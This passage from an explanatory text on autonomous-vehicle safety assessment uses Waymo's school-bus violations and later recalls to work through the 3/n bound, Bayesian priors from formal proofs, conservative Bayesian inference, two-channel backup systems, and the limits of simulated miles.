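To test the rule, engineers have to count encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. Waymo told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations came from about 21,000 encounters over seven weeks, or one citation per 1,750 encounters. The real violation rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. Even at one in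 1,750, a test of 1,000 encounters would have had a better than even chance of finding no violation. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 encounters without a violation would show that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The fleet could collect those in ten weeks, provided that Waymo recorded every violation and didn't change the software.

Waymo also said it was confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, and mentioned that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a school bus for both, and Waymo gave neither figure. Waymo's failures also have a common cause, because every car runs the same software. The school district's police told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but that the Waymo cars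 kept committing violations.

Later recalls suggest that the problem extended beyond school buses. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. In July, it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

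### How a proof can enter the estimate

The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how the software was built, so a carefully proved program and a hastily written one get the same bound from the same failure-free record. With Bayes' rule, an assessor can use the proof to set a starting belief, or *prior*, about the program's reliability and then update it with the test results.

A *demand* is an occasion on which the software has to do a particular job. For the school-bus rule, a demand is an encounter with a stopped bus. Suppose an assessor studies a proof and gives a probability of 0.5 that the software is free of the relevant fault. If the fault is there, the software fails on average on one demand in 10,000. Suppose also that the software then handles 10,000 demands without a failure.

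- Software without the fault was certain to produce this record.
- Software with the fault had a chance of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

The probability that the software is free of the fault is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

After 30,000 demands without a failure, it would be 0.95. If the assessor had found the proof more convincing and started at 0.9, it would have reached 0.96 after the first 10,000 demands.

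In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) credits Bev Littlewood with the idea behind this calculation, that one can give a probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the relevant way. Rushby presents the idea as a way of connecting proofs, which aim to show that software is correct, to regulators' targets, which are usually rates.

The weak point is the assumed failure rate of faulty software, because the assessor seldom has a good reason to prefer one rate to another. If the fault caused a failure only once in a million demands, faulty software would have a 99% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failing. The clean record would then raise the probability that the software is fault-free only from 0.5 to 0.5025.

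### Assuming less about the prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids some of this guesswork. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is far below the human rate. Many complete priors fit that belief, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars so that assessors could include evidence from before the road tests.

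In this example, the assessor has said nothing about the remaining 10%. The least favourable choice is to put all of it just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. With p for the human death rate, the probability that the car is safer than a human driver after n miles without a death is about

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻ᵖⁿ).

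This reaches 95% when pn is about 0.75, or after 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this with RAND's 275 million miles. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior, as results with other priors show.

| Prior confidence that the death rate is far below the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
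| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor was already convinced before any road test, so none is needed. The method is therefore conservative about everything except the assessor's starting belief, and the result will be too optimistic if that belief is.

The saving in miles can also disappear once deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* examines a case with 43 deaths, about the number RAND's model would predict over the 5 billion miles needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. With the paper's priors, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

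### A backup that may be perfect

Proofs are most convincing for small programs, but a driverless car's planner is large. One way round this is the design discussed earlier, which pairs a complex planner with a simple backup. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor can't just multiply the failure rates of the planner and backup, because their failures may not be independent.

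Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace B's failure rate with the probability that B is not perfect. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, whatever A does.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B is imperfect.

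If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one failure in 100,000 demands. Multiplying is legitimate here because B either has a fault or doesn't. Fog can make B more likely to fail, but it can't make B more likely to contain a fault.

This figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. The assessor sees a 99% chance that the system never fails in this way and a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so whichever possibility is true holds for all of them.

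The bound has several conditions. Littlewood and Rushby begin with systems that either channel can bring to a safe state. Some systems can simply shut down, but a car in traffic may have no action that is always safe, as the Cruise crash showed. B must also be simple enough, and analysed thoroughly enough, to make a claim of perfection plausible. B can also create danger by intervening unnecessarily, for example by braking hard on a motorway. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such errors and to monitored designs proposed for aircraft.

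The multiplication works if the two numbers are known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the same mistake could make both estimates too low. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both channels follow a wrong requirement and therefore always fail. That possibility alone makes the probability that both fail at least 0.0001, ten times the original bound. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for such dependence by estimating just three quantities.

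### Where the probability comes from

All these calculations start from a number such as 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01, and no formula turns a proof into that number. A requirement for the school-bus rule shows what the assessor has to judge:

□ ((*stopped* ∧ B *signals*) → ○ (*stopped* ∨ ¬B *signals*)).

Here B again means "the car believes". If the car has stopped and believes that a bus is signalling, at the next step it must either still be stopped or no longer believe the bus is signalling.

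If Waymo's decision software had represented its beliefs explicitly, engineers could have model checked this requirement with every combination of them, including the one in which the car believes that the bus is signalling and that the car is in its way. This check could have found the wrong priority in the period before August 2025, when the feature was already in the software but did no visible harm. Road miles from that period were poor evidence about the fault because the cars so rarely reached the situation that triggers it.

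The same proof would not have ruled out the incident of 12 January. After the remote assistant answered "No", the car presumably no longer believed that the bus was signalling, so driving on satisfied the requirement. An assessor who treated the proof as evidence that cars never pass stopped school buses would have been wrong, even if every step was correct.

It is better to apply the proof only to the decision and estimate the false beliefs separately. Suppose that the car misjudges a bus's signals in one encounter in 5,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the decision rule is faulty, and that a faulty rule fails once in 1,000 encounters. The chance of a violation is then at most

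1/5,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.00025,

or one in 4,000 encounters. A flawless proof of the decision rule would remove the second term and improve this only to one in 5,000. With these numbers, better recognition of bus signals would be worth much more than a better proof.

Even for the decision rule alone, the assessor has to consider whether the requirement is right, whether the model matches the code, whether the assumptions hold and whether the checker has a bug. Rushby lists hazards like these to formal verification, discusses how to counter each and proposes relative weights for them. If each of these four problems has a 1% chance of being present, the chance of at least one can be almost 4%, well above the 0.01 in the two-channel example. The earlier cases suggest that 1% may be optimistic for a new model. For example, BERT 2's model greatly overestimated the robot's success rate.

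A track record would be a better basis for the number than intuition. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* considers how experience with earlier, similar systems could support such a number. By the 3/n bound, a developer would need about 300 comparable systems, all verified in the same way and free of the relevant fault, to claim a 1% chance of imperfection at 95% confidence. A car maker would probably struggle to find 300 comparable decision layers, or to establish that none of them had a fault.

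Without such a record, the prior is an expert's opinion expressed as a number. Writing it down still helps, because others can dispute it and see how much it affects the conclusion. If a car meets its target with a prior of 0.9 but falls far short with 0.5, the case for releasing it depends more on the assessor's opinion than on the test miles.

### Updates and simulated miles

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, but discarding all of that evidence would be too strict. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the software is free of a certain fault, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing it. One update lowers the confidence to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Ten updates without any new tests lower it to about 57%.

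Zhao, Robu and colleagues took another approach to updates, using 51 months of data from Waymo's public road tests to study how often human drivers took over from the software. Their *reliability growth models* fit a trend to these takeovers as developers find and fix faults. A falling trend is some evidence that the updates have helped overall, but extending it into the future assumes that the next update will be like the earlier ones. The August 2025 release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do and caused a new kind of failure, which a trend in human takeovers would not have predicted.

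Proofs have the advantage that engineers can repeat them. They can run a 12-hour check, like the one for the platoon agent, on every release, whereas a new version starts with no road miles. But a proof covers only the requirements someone has written down. To cover waiting for school buses, someone would have had to write that requirement before August 2025.

Simulated miles are also quick to repeat, and a company can run far more of them than it could ever drive. But a simulated mile counts as evidence about a fault only if the simulator can produce the situation that triggers it. Return to the assessor who gives a probability of 0.5 that the software is free of a fault, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the simulator leaves out whatever would expose it. Faulty software then has at least a 20% chance of a clean record, however many miles it drives in the simulator. The assessor's confidence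 can therefore never rise above

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

A billion more simulated miles would not change this limit. To raise it, engineers have to reduce the 20%, for example by checking whether the simulator reproduces failures that have already happened on the road. For school buses, that would mean simulating lights that are hard to recognise and remote assistants who give the wrong answer.
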